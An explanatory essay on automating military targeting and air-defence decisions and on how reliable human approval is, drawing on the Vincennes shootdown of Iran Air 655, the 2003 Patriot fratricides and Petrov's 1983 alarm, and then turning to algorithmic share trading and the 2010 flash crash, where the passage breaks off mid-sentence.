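# Automating military command decisions, and how reliable human approval is

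## Command decisions, the approval step and the pressure of speed

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces and decide on the use of weapons. People once made all of these decisions, using machines to measure and calculate. Since the 1950s, computers have taken over tracking targets, later aiming weapons and, on warships from the late 1970s, firing them unless an operator intervened. In the last ten years, armed forces have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) to propose what to attack.

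Delegation means letting a machine make a decision that a person used to make or approve. A decision-support system recommends targets or plans and leaves the decision to a person. How much the two differ in practice depends on what that person does with the recommendations. An officer who approves every one has delegated the decisions to the software, even if nobody has said so.

Much of the argument about delegation depends on the catch rate, which is the share of a machine's wrong recommendations that the human check stops. This rate is hard to measure in war. A check that stops nine bad strikes in ten justifies a good deal of delay, but if it stops only one in ten, the delay achieves very little, and the question is then what evidence would justify dropping the check.

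### An attack from detection to damage

The US Department of Defense's joint targeting manual (2018) divides the attack on a target that turns up during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the find step, a drone's camera might pick up a vehicle under trees that could be a mobile missile launcher. Staff may then pursue it, pass it to slower planning, keep watching it or drop it. In the fix step, they point more sensors at it, work out its exact position, confirm what it is (which the manual calls "positive identification") and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. In the track step, they keep it in view. If the sensors lose it, staff have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

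Most of the deliberation happens in the target step. Operations staff validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and any other restrictions. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and submit an option to whoever has the authority to approve it. In the engage step, the crew of an aircraft or battery must receive and understand the order, while checks on the target's identity continue. Someone then assesses the damage, and a commander may authorise another shot if a miss is confirmed.

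The targeting decision, which permits forces to attack a given person, object or place, is made at validation. For targets planned in advance, it is made earlier, when the joint force commander approves a ranked list. The engagement decision is to fire at a particular target at a particular moment. It begins with the approval that ends the target step, but a late change in identification can still reverse it until the weapon is released. Neither decision is made during the find, fix and track steps. But the object is identified in those steps, so an officer can follow every rule in the manual and still approve a strike that kills a lorry driver because the lorry was misidentified.

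Armed forces shorten this sequence even without AI. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps by itself, with a much shorter approval. For fleeting targets, the manual advises deciding as much as possible beforehand.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers describe a person's role in these decisions relative to "the loop", the cycle from detection to action. A human is in the loop if the system acts only after a person approves each action, and on the loop if the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* makes the same distinction. A human is out of the loop if people only set the rules beforehand and nobody can approve or stop the individual action. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, contrast "management by consent"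 with "management by exception", which is close to the difference between in and on the loop.

Labels such as "human in the loop" mean little without the number of seconds the person has to decide. The Washington Times (2024) applies this label to Israel's Iron Dome, which detects a rocket, predicts its path and then lets a person decide whether to launch an interceptor. The captain of an American destroyer in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi militia began firing missiles at ships in late 2023, is also a human in the loop. Commander Justin Smith of the USS Mason told CBS television, in an interview transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, that the crew sees such missiles one to two minutes out, which leaves the captain 9 to 15 seconds to choose an action.

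Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a warship's last defence, by contrast fires unless an operator stops it. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* fact file, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a missile, then checks whether it has destroyed the missile. The operator can break off the engagement with a manual override, according to a training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx on a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or 306 metres a second. At that speed the missile was five or six seconds from impact, which left an operator that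 long to notice a mistake, understand it and press the override button.

| Arrangement | What the person can still do | Time to do it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve or refuse; without approval the system does nothing | 9 to 15 seconds for a destroyer captain in the Red Sea, far longer for a planned strike | Iron Dome |
| On the loop | Stop an action that the system has started | 5 or 6 seconds with the missile a mile away | Phalanx in automatic mode |
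| Out of the loop | Nothing about this action; people can change the rules for the next one | None | A drone that completes its attack after losing its radio link |

These are settings more than kinds of machine. Another training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes how the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which connects a ship's radars to its short-range weapons, either recommends engaging to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself. Some weapons also fit more than one row. Whether a human is in the loop for the Navy's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, for example, depends on the stage of its flight. According to Breaking Defense, a person launches it at a specific ship, but on arrival the missile's own computer has to pick that ship out from decoys and other vessels, possibly civilian ones.

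### Too little time

The clearest argument for taking people out of the approval step comes from geometry. A radar cannot see a low-flying missile beyond the curve of the Earth. The distance at which the missile appears is roughly

d = √(2kRh₁) + √(2kRh₂)

where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), k is a factor of 4/3 because the atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downward, h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile. With an antenna 20 metres up and a missile 5 metres above the waves, the two terms are 18.4 and 9.2 km, so the missile comes into view at about 27.6 km, or 15 nautical miles. Real conditions are often worse. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, who helped to design the Ship Self-Defense System at Johns Hopkins University, work with a horizon of about 10 nautical miles.

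A missile 10 nautical miles from a ship takes about 60 seconds to reach it at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, and 27 seconds at twice the speed of sound. Prengaman and colleagues consider a missile flying half a nautical mile a second, which takes 20 seconds. They give 15 seconds as a typical time for a manual decision. By the time the officer has decided, the missile is 2.5 nautical miles away and the ship has not yet launched its interceptor.

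For a single subsonic missile the same arithmetic is less forbidding, since 15 seconds out of 60 still leaves time to shoot. The Red Sea crews made decisions of this sort for months. What tightens the case is that one shot is rarely enough. If each engagement has a probability p of defeating a missile, and the ship has time for M engagements against each of N missiles, the chance that none gets through is

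(1 − (1 − p)ᴹ)ᴺ

on the simplifying assumption that the shots are independent. Take four missiles and a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time. With three engagements per missile the ship stops the whole raid 97 per cent of the time, with two 85 per cent, and with one 41 per cent. A pause for approval that uses up one engagement per missile can therefore multiply the risk of a hit by five. That is a strong reason to automate, and it is also specific to a ship under attack by fast missiles. A parked launcher or a man in a house seldom imposes a 20-second limit.

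### Too many targets

Outside missile defence, the pressure comes mostly from the volume of decisions. The Pentagon wants a network that gathers sensor data from a whole battlefield and matches targets with weapons in seconds. A kill chain is the whole sequence from detecting a target to destroying it. Breaking Defense quotes Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the US Air Force asking what "thousands of kill chains" at once would mean for humans in the loop.

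In a hypothetical example, ten analysts who each spend half an hour on a candidate target can examine 240 in a twelve-hour shift. If software nominates 1,000 in that time, they can either leave about three-quarters of them unexamined or spend only about seven minutes on each. Either way, most of the checking is lost, even though the approval step remains in place and no incoming missile is forcing a quick decision.

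Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, expect officers who can't keep up with machine recommendations to improvise in three ways. They will approve many recommendations at once, defer to the machine without the required scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer cases reach them. Hill and Gerras argue that approving recommendations in bundles turns a human in the loop, who approves each decision, into a human on the loop, who only supervises, even though people still call the arrangement "in the loop". Their essay relies on psychology and a few quotations from Israeli intelligence officers, so it offers a plausible account of how approval could fail but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

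In February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, told a symposium that he doubted a person could keep approving each decision an autonomous system makes. "I don't think that's possible anymore," he said. The Washington Times reported that he added there would always be a responsible party who understands the technology's limits and answers for deploying it. Under this approach, a person decides whether to switch the system on instead of approving each action. The department drew this reading from Directive 3000.09, its 2023 policy on autonomous weapons.

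### From approving shots to approving rules

Air defence had made that move decades earlier. In 1943, engineers developed a director for naval anti-aircraft guns that one man steered by handlebars (Emch, 1992). He chose and tracked the target, and the machine calculated where to aim. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force's SAGE network linked radars to large computers that turned the echoes into tracks and calculated courses for interceptors. Officers at consoles still decided which aircraft to intercept.

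Automation went further on ships. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) links this change to a series of missile attacks. A Styx missile sank the Israeli destroyer Elath in 1967. French-made Exocets sank HMS Sheffield in 1982 and nearly sank the USS Stark in 1987, when the United States was not at war. The US Navy tested Phalanx at sea in 1977 and production began the next year, according to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. The larger Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems also acquired automatic modes. USS Ashland, the first ship with the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), deployed in October 1997.

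In that system, officers approve automatic engagements before any attack by filling in a "doctrine statement" for each sector around the ship. An example from Prengaman and colleagues covers airborne radar tracks faster than 500 knots. It sets the identity threshold at "unknown", allows two missiles, and puts missiles and the gun on automatic and decoys on semi-automatic. When a track meets every criterion, the system orders the engagement. Officers can also choose how much evidence the system needs that the track is real, "Normal" or "Sensitive". On "Sensitive", the system fires sooner but is slightly more likely to fire at nothing. An officer who selects that setting may therefore be making part of the engagement decision hours before the object appears on radar.

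The designers also specified how often the machine could be wrong. It could give an operator a false recommendation once in x hours, where x is classified. The limits were stricter when it fired without human approval, at once in 10x hours for ordinary gun fire and once in 100x hours for missile launches. Quick-reaction automatic fire was an exception, with the same limit as a recommendation. Engineers could measure these rates day after day at a land-based test site without firing anything, which gave them an unusually good chance to gather evidence before delegating decisions to the machine.

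The latest step began around 2017, when the Pentagon's Project Maven applied machine learning to drone video. According to Breaking Defense, its former director admitted that early versions were right a little more than half the time. Maven and its successors work at the start of the attack sequence. Phalanx is limited to the narrow task of assessing a fast object heading for the ship, whereas a target recommender proposes who or what is an enemy, which is close to deciding what to attack. An officer also cannot look up the recommender's criteria, because it learned them from examples.

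In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe a general pattern in which human judgment moves into design and policy as AI systems become more autonomous, and people no longer deliberate at the point of action. They see the main danger as passive oversight more than autonomy itself. The rules approach works only if someone has foreseen the situation in which a rule will apply, which is plausible for sea-skimming missiles but much less so in a city.

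### Two ways to misjudge a machine

Keeping a person at the approval step helps only if that person can tell good advice from bad. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine raised no alert. Cowen and Williams list monotony, fatigue and long stable periods with few critical decisions among its causes.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when the advice is right. A crew that dismisses a correct missile warning because of false alarms the day before can lose its ship.

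Training staff to be more suspicious of automated recommendations may lead them to approve fewer wrong ones but reject more correct ones. A commander needs to know both error rates before concluding that a human check makes an attack safer.

Besides speed, automation offers consistency, because a machine applies the same threshold in the fourth hour of a night watch as in the first. It can also detect things that people miss. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the US Army's work on future armoured vehicles, said that soldiers scanning through a gunsight pick up between 80 and 85 per cent of what is there. This was a conference remark about spotting targets, which is easier than judging whether to shoot them. Still, machines are fallible, but the people who would otherwise do these tasks also make mistakes and are often tired. Hill and Gerras go further and suggest that an AI built to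 weigh risks to human life might make more compassionate choices than a hurried officer with a decision aid.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues the opposite. Advocates of automation often cite the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the American strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making in conflict, as a reason to go faster. According to the article, Boyd cared most about orientation, making sense of a situation from experience and context, which machines do badly when the situation is new. The article also accepts that automation is generally an asset where information is good and the judgment fairly predictable. Defending a warship against a sea-skimming missile usually comes close to meeting both conditions, while deciding whether a man in a house belongs to an armed group often meets neither.

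## Air defence: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootings of 2003

The US military began automating air defence after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and the threat of atomic bombers sped up the work, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). Automatic fire suits skies where nearly everything approaching is hostile, but most of the traffic over the Persian Gulf in 1988 and Iraq in 2003 was airliners or friendly aircraft. In the Gulf, the crew of an American cruiser acted on a belief that the data on their own consoles contradicted and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. In Iraq, Patriot missile batteries killed three British and American airmen because of a mistake that began in the software.

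### How Aegis divides the work

The cruiser, USS Vincennes, carried the Aegis combat system, which combines a powerful radar, computers that track every object the radar detects, and the ship's anti-aircraft missiles. The crew can choose how much of an engagement to automate. In manual mode, they choose the target and the weapon. In semi-automatic mode, the computers prepare the shot and a person fires it. Another mode automates most of the remaining steps but still requires a person to act before launch. Only the fully automatic mode fires at any tracked object that meets stored criteria "without a human pulling the trigger on each shot" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Hands on the Trigger*, 2026).

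The crew of Vincennes fired manually. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the engagement from the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks and many of the operators' button presses. The captain turned a firing key, an officer selected the missile, and another operator pressed "firing authorize". One operator tried more than 20 times to assign a guidance radar to the target, but the system did not accept the command until the officer responsible, who kept pressing the wrong button, had completed his part of the sequence. Even the ship's one working Phalanx gun, though set to automatic, had "hold fire" switched on.

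Aegis was running some automatic rules that morning. One labelled high-flying tracks as "assumed enemy" if they moved at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, at least about three times the airliner's speed. Others were meant to alert the crew when aircraft came within certain distances, but the tapes show no alert during the engagement. The system marked the airliner's track as "tactically significant" about a minute after detecting it. The published timeline does not show it recommending a shot.

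### The minutes before firing

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes and the frigate USS Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired at the cruiser's helicopter. US intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by its air force and airlines.

Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track coming from Iran. A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no match. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai,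 and the late departure.

The crew also had IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Both airliners and many military aircraft answer in Mode III, while Mode II is military. At about 06:50 the sailor supervising identification announced a Mode II reply with code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator put "F-14" on the large screen, and the captain's adviser on air threats radioed that identification to the fleet commander.

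Within the same minute one of the ship's guns jammed. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. At 06:51 an officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had said he would fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, and the fleet commander had agreed, provided he warned it first. When it reached 20 miles Rogers held fire, partly because his ship had picked up no fighter radar.

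Then a petty officer who coordinated track information began reporting that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed. He repeated this at every pause in the conversation, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers turned the key at 06:54:05. The first of two missiles hit 38 seconds later, 8 miles from the ship. The table compares the tapes with the crew's reports and later testimony.

| | On the tapes | What crew members reported or recalled |
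|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | One Mode II reply, code 1100; Mode III code recalled as 6675 |
| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet, according to one air controller |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | Between 6,000 and 8,000 feet, descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | About 445 to 450 knots |

Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The wreckage fell through that height about 33 seconds after the first missile hit the aircraft.

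### What Aegis had right

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the inquiry's report that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and had never been advertised as able to. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case as an example of harmful algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output, but the inquiry does not support that description.

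The system had the aircraft's correct position, course, speed, altitude and transponder code. Someone who also knew the air route and the timetable could have inferred from these that it was an airliner, though not with certainty, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civilian routes. The crew had wrongly entered the airliner's identity in the system as "F-14".

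Fogarty thought Rogers "might not" have fired if he had relied only on information from Aegis. Crowe doubted that any single error was decisive. He argued that without the F-14 report, the track would have stayed "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it in the same way. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal.

The crew unknowingly overrode correct measurements from Aegis. The petty officer who reported a dive seems to have believed that his console showed one.

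### How a climbing aircraft came to be diving

The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner's track, his IFF equipment began querying a zone around it, but the zone did not move with the track. For almost 90 seconds he followed the airliner on his screen while still querying the airfield behind it. Unusual atmospheric conditions carried radio signals much farther than normal, so a transponder on the runway could reply. The stationary zone was a design flaw, and it made the equipment appear to support a false identification.

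The report of a dive is harder to explain. Fogarty called in navy medical experts, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a man who is sure that a fighter is attacking may unconsciously distort what he perceives to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The petty officer may have read out the shrinking range and listeners mistaken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures himself.

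Either error would have been easy to catch. The captain's adviser had the correct altitude on his console but did not look. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he knew those people to be reliable. Rogers was watching a large screen that could not show altitude in real time, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. Rogers had also made his best air-warfare officer his adviser, a job that included talking to the fleet by radio. This left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have checked the reports, and Crist concluded that the move had removed a double check.

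Three other men supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they were repeating what they had all heard over their headsets, their agreement added little evidence. This would be an example of what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

Most of the other clues that worried Rogers were ones an airliner would have produced too. Vincennes had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centre of the airway, so any flight to Dubai on that route would have seemed to come straight at it. The aircraft did not answer warnings, but a pilot climbing out of Bandar Abbas had to talk to two sets of controllers and probably was not listening to the civilian distress frequency. In the language of probability, a clue shifts the odds of "fighter" against "airliner" by the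 ratio

P(clue | fighter) / P(clue | airliner)

and for a silent aircraft flying steadily down that airway the ratio was not far from one. Altitude would have helped more. Fogarty considered it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, although Crowe pointed out that a fighter at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked.

In the month before the shooting, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, even though more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week. A crew that learned from those encounters would also expect an aircraft it had to challenge to be military.

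Another possible explanation is that some of the crew read the wrong aircraft's data after a change of track number. Vincennes first tracked Flight 655 as 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides was using. At 06:51 a British warship gave 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone who then selected the old number would have seen that aircraft's data. One operator on Vincennes selected it for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speeds that some of the crew later gave for Flight 655. The similar speeds may well be a coincidence, and Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships.

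USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, offers a partial comparison. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was a regular Iranian passenger flight, though the officer in charge did not recall hearing them say so. Its captain saw an altitude reading of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat. His decision was easier than the Vincennes captain's because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and his ship was not in the gunfight.

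### Blame and repairs

False information about Flight 655 persisted after the shootdown. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that when those findings leaked, the blame shifted toward the sailors and away from Aegis.

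Officials placed little blame on anyone on board, and Fogarty found no negligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* says the inquiry faulted a Commander Lustig for failing to verify what he told Rogers, but the U.S. Department of Defense ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Central Command had reported. The American military was judging its own officers, so its verdict deserves less weight than the tapes, which witnesses from the USS Sides corroborated.

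Blaming the crew also overlooks problems with the equipment. *Machine Failing* (2024) includes the Vincennes shootdown among four accidents that it attributes to poor contact between the users and developers of military software. The IFF zone that did not move with the aircraft and the screen that did not show altitude fit that account, although neither prevented the adviser from glancing at his own console.

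Crowe insisted that Aegis had performed as designed, but he asked for the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the IFF zone follow the selected track, and suggested live missile exercises in which some of the drones would fly like airliners. Crist promised to correct the order under which every track from Iran was classified as an assumed enemy.

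In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed a second. Both airmen in the downed aircraft ejected and survived.

### Patriot in Iraq

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where a few soldiers watch the tracks. The software classifies each track by how the object flies, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. Depending on the mode, the system then recommends an engagement to the operator or begins one that the operator can stop.

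During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, although batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were protecting. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the missiles did no damage.

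Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. In March the software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, and a battery shot it down, killing both crew. In April the software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the aircraft was shot down, killing the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

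Breaking Defense puts the total at 11 Patriot launches, of which two hit allied aircraft, or 18 per cent. That sounds like a very inaccurate classifier. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so the system shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Both figures describe the same performance. If E is the number of enemy missiles engaged, F the number of friendly flights and q the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft on any one flight, then the expected share of engagements that hit friends is about

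qF / (qF + E)

With E at 9 and F at 41,000, q would have to be less than one in 450,000 to bring that share below 1 per cent. If a battery faced 900 missiles instead of nine, with the same q and the same friendly traffic, the share would be about 0.2 per cent. The same software can therefore appear much safer in one war than in another. The calculation assumes that every flight was equally exposed, but many never came near a battery and others passed several. The board thought that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

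### What the inquiries blamed

The board found three main shortfalls. The first was that Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF meant to identify coalition aircraft as friendly, "performed very poorly". The same failures had appeared in many training exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed them.

The second was the isolation of Patriot batteries. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft lacked the links and software to share what they detected and match their tracks, although commanders tended to assume that they did so. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak. Its operators had few ways to find out whether another radar showed an aircraft where theirs showed a missile.

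The third shortfall was how the Army operated Patriot. The procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but it was poorly suited to a campaign in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built or tested for and the conditions it is used in. The operators' training was also meant for different conditions, so the human check was weakest when the classifier was least reliable.

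It is uncertain how much each failure contributed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss, though other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. The board was more cautious, describing complex chains of failures and often too little data to establish exact causes.

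John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, argued in a CNAS paper quoted by Breaking Defense that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic. He called the state between manual control and reliable full automation the "dangerous middle ground". Operators in this state spend most of their time watching a machine make correct decisions, so they get little practice in judging tracks and have little reason to stay alert. Yet they must notice a rare error and step in within seconds. Experiments have since measured how often people miss such errors.

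The second shooting supports Hawley's view. Before White's death, the Army had already responded to the loss of the Tornado with new safety measures intended to put people firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense. The Army can order a new procedure in a day, but that doesn't give a crew experience in telling a false missile from a real one.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use similar technology quite differently, and that their doctrine and training can either build in automation bias or help reduce it. The Vincennes case shows that keeping people in charge of each step can also fail, though in a different way.

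Neither the board nor Hawley reports what share of wrong classifications Patriot crews caught. Two wrong engagements got past the human check, but calculating the share also requires the number of wrong classifications that operators stopped, which an inquiry into shootings does not count.

### What changed after 2003

The board recommended repairing Mode IV, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, improving the links between air defences and giving operators more control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to support this. Crews following the procedure that led to the deaths of three airmen also dealt with all nine missiles. If crews use their added control to pause over every track, they may let a missile through.

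The board hoped that a successor called MEADS, with better connections and radars covering all directions, would solve part of the problem by about 2015. The United States later dropped MEADS. It has since replaced Mode IV with a newer standard, Mode 5, and the Army's Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System is designed to combine data from Patriot, Aegis and other radars. These changes address the missing links directly, but only tests with many friendly aircraft in the sky could show whether operators now judge tracks better.

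### The alarm that Petrov disbelieved

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, followed by four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust. Petrov later said he had reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not trust it, and independent ground radars showed nothing. He had minutes to think and was not under fire. Even so, he said afterwards that he had not been certain. The case is famous because he was right, so it cannot be used to estimate how often officers in his position would be.

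Petrov could check the alarm against a different sensor and against his idea of what an attack should look like. A Patriot crew with a weak link to headquarters had little to check its system against. The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude on their consoles and a second ship tracking the same aircraft, but their idea of an attack misled them. A person can therefore fail by overruling a machine as well as by obeying it, and these incidents are too few to show which failure is more common.

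## Share trading: the 2010 crash, Knight Capital and Citigroup

Stock exchanges record every trade, with its time and the accounts on both sides, so investigators can reconstruct a trading failure in more detail than a mistake by an air-defence crew. Trading firms have also gone further than most armed forces in giving up human approval. During the 1990s and 2000s they largely stopped having people approve individual orders and relied instead on limits, pauses and monitoring. These safeguards worked poorly in a crash across the American market in 2010, in a software fault that nearly destroyed the broker Knight Capital in 2012, and after a typing mistake at Citigroup's London office in 2022.

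### From the trading floor to the speed race

On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a trader called a specialist managed trading in each share and had a duty to keep it orderly, if necessary by buying when few others would. In 1997 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only by computer. The exchange's software matches the best-priced orders first and, when prices are equal, the earliest. No trader in that market has a duty to keep buying, according to *The Flash Crash* (2017) by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

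A fund manager who wants to sell a million shares now typically enters one "parent" order, and an algorithm splits it into thousands of small "child" orders, choosing when to place each one and often at what price. The manager is in the loop for the parent order and at best on the loop for the child orders. High-frequency trading firms automate more of their trading. People mainly set the rules, and programs follow them to buy and sell all day, usually holding what they buy only briefly.

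*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) explains why these firms can't stop spending heavily to be slightly faster than one another. A firm that has offered to trade at a certain price must withdraw the offer when news makes the price out of date. Its rivals see the same news and try to trade at the old price before it can do so. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so one firm's message is always handled first. If N equally fast firms are in the race, including the one that made the offer, that firm loses with probability (N − 1)/N, or nine times in ten when there are ten firms.

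Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth v, and each can pay c for a faster connection. If neither pays, each expects to win v/2. If only one pays, it gets v − c and the other gets nothing. If both pay, each expects v/2 − c. As long as c is less than v/2, each firm does better by paying, whatever its rival does, so both pay and both end up poorer than if neither had. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

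Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races from London exchange messages, including the failed attempts that ordinary trading records leave out. They found about one race a minute in each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to a light, long enough for 20,000 such races one after another. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth half of the smallest possible price step, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the total at stake in such races across the world's share markets is around $5 billion a year.

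Traders compete over millionths of a second because exchanges chose to process orders continuously, whereas a destroyer captain has only seconds to decide because of the speed of a missile and the curve of the Earth. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders over short fixed intervals and matching each batch in a single auction, so that arriving a millionth of a second earlier would hardly ever matter. They also expect batching to make small flash crashes less likely, partly because it allows for the limits on how fast computers can work. Most large exchanges have kept continuous trading.

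### 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous on 6 May 2010, largely because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulators of shares and futures, did not name the seller. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) cited widespread reports that the seller was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm. The firm said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

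The seller used an algorithm whose only rule was to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Over the previous three days, an average of about 2.4 million contracts had traded in each 405-minute session. At that pace, the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours to complete the order. Instead, it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute.

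The rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, but some of the volume came from the algorithm's own sales. Let B be the number of contracts that would have changed hands in a minute anyway, and k the number that change hands for each one the algorithm sells, counting the sale itself and every resale. Then the volume in minute t is

Vₜ = B + 0.09k Vₜ₋₁

which settles at B/(1 − 0.09k). If buyers keep what they buy, k is 1 and volume rises by about 10 per cent. If each contract changes hands five times, volume rises by 82 per cent, and above about eleven times it grows without limit. On that day, fast traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. A frightened market also trades more for its own reasons, so this loop accounts for only part of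 the surge.

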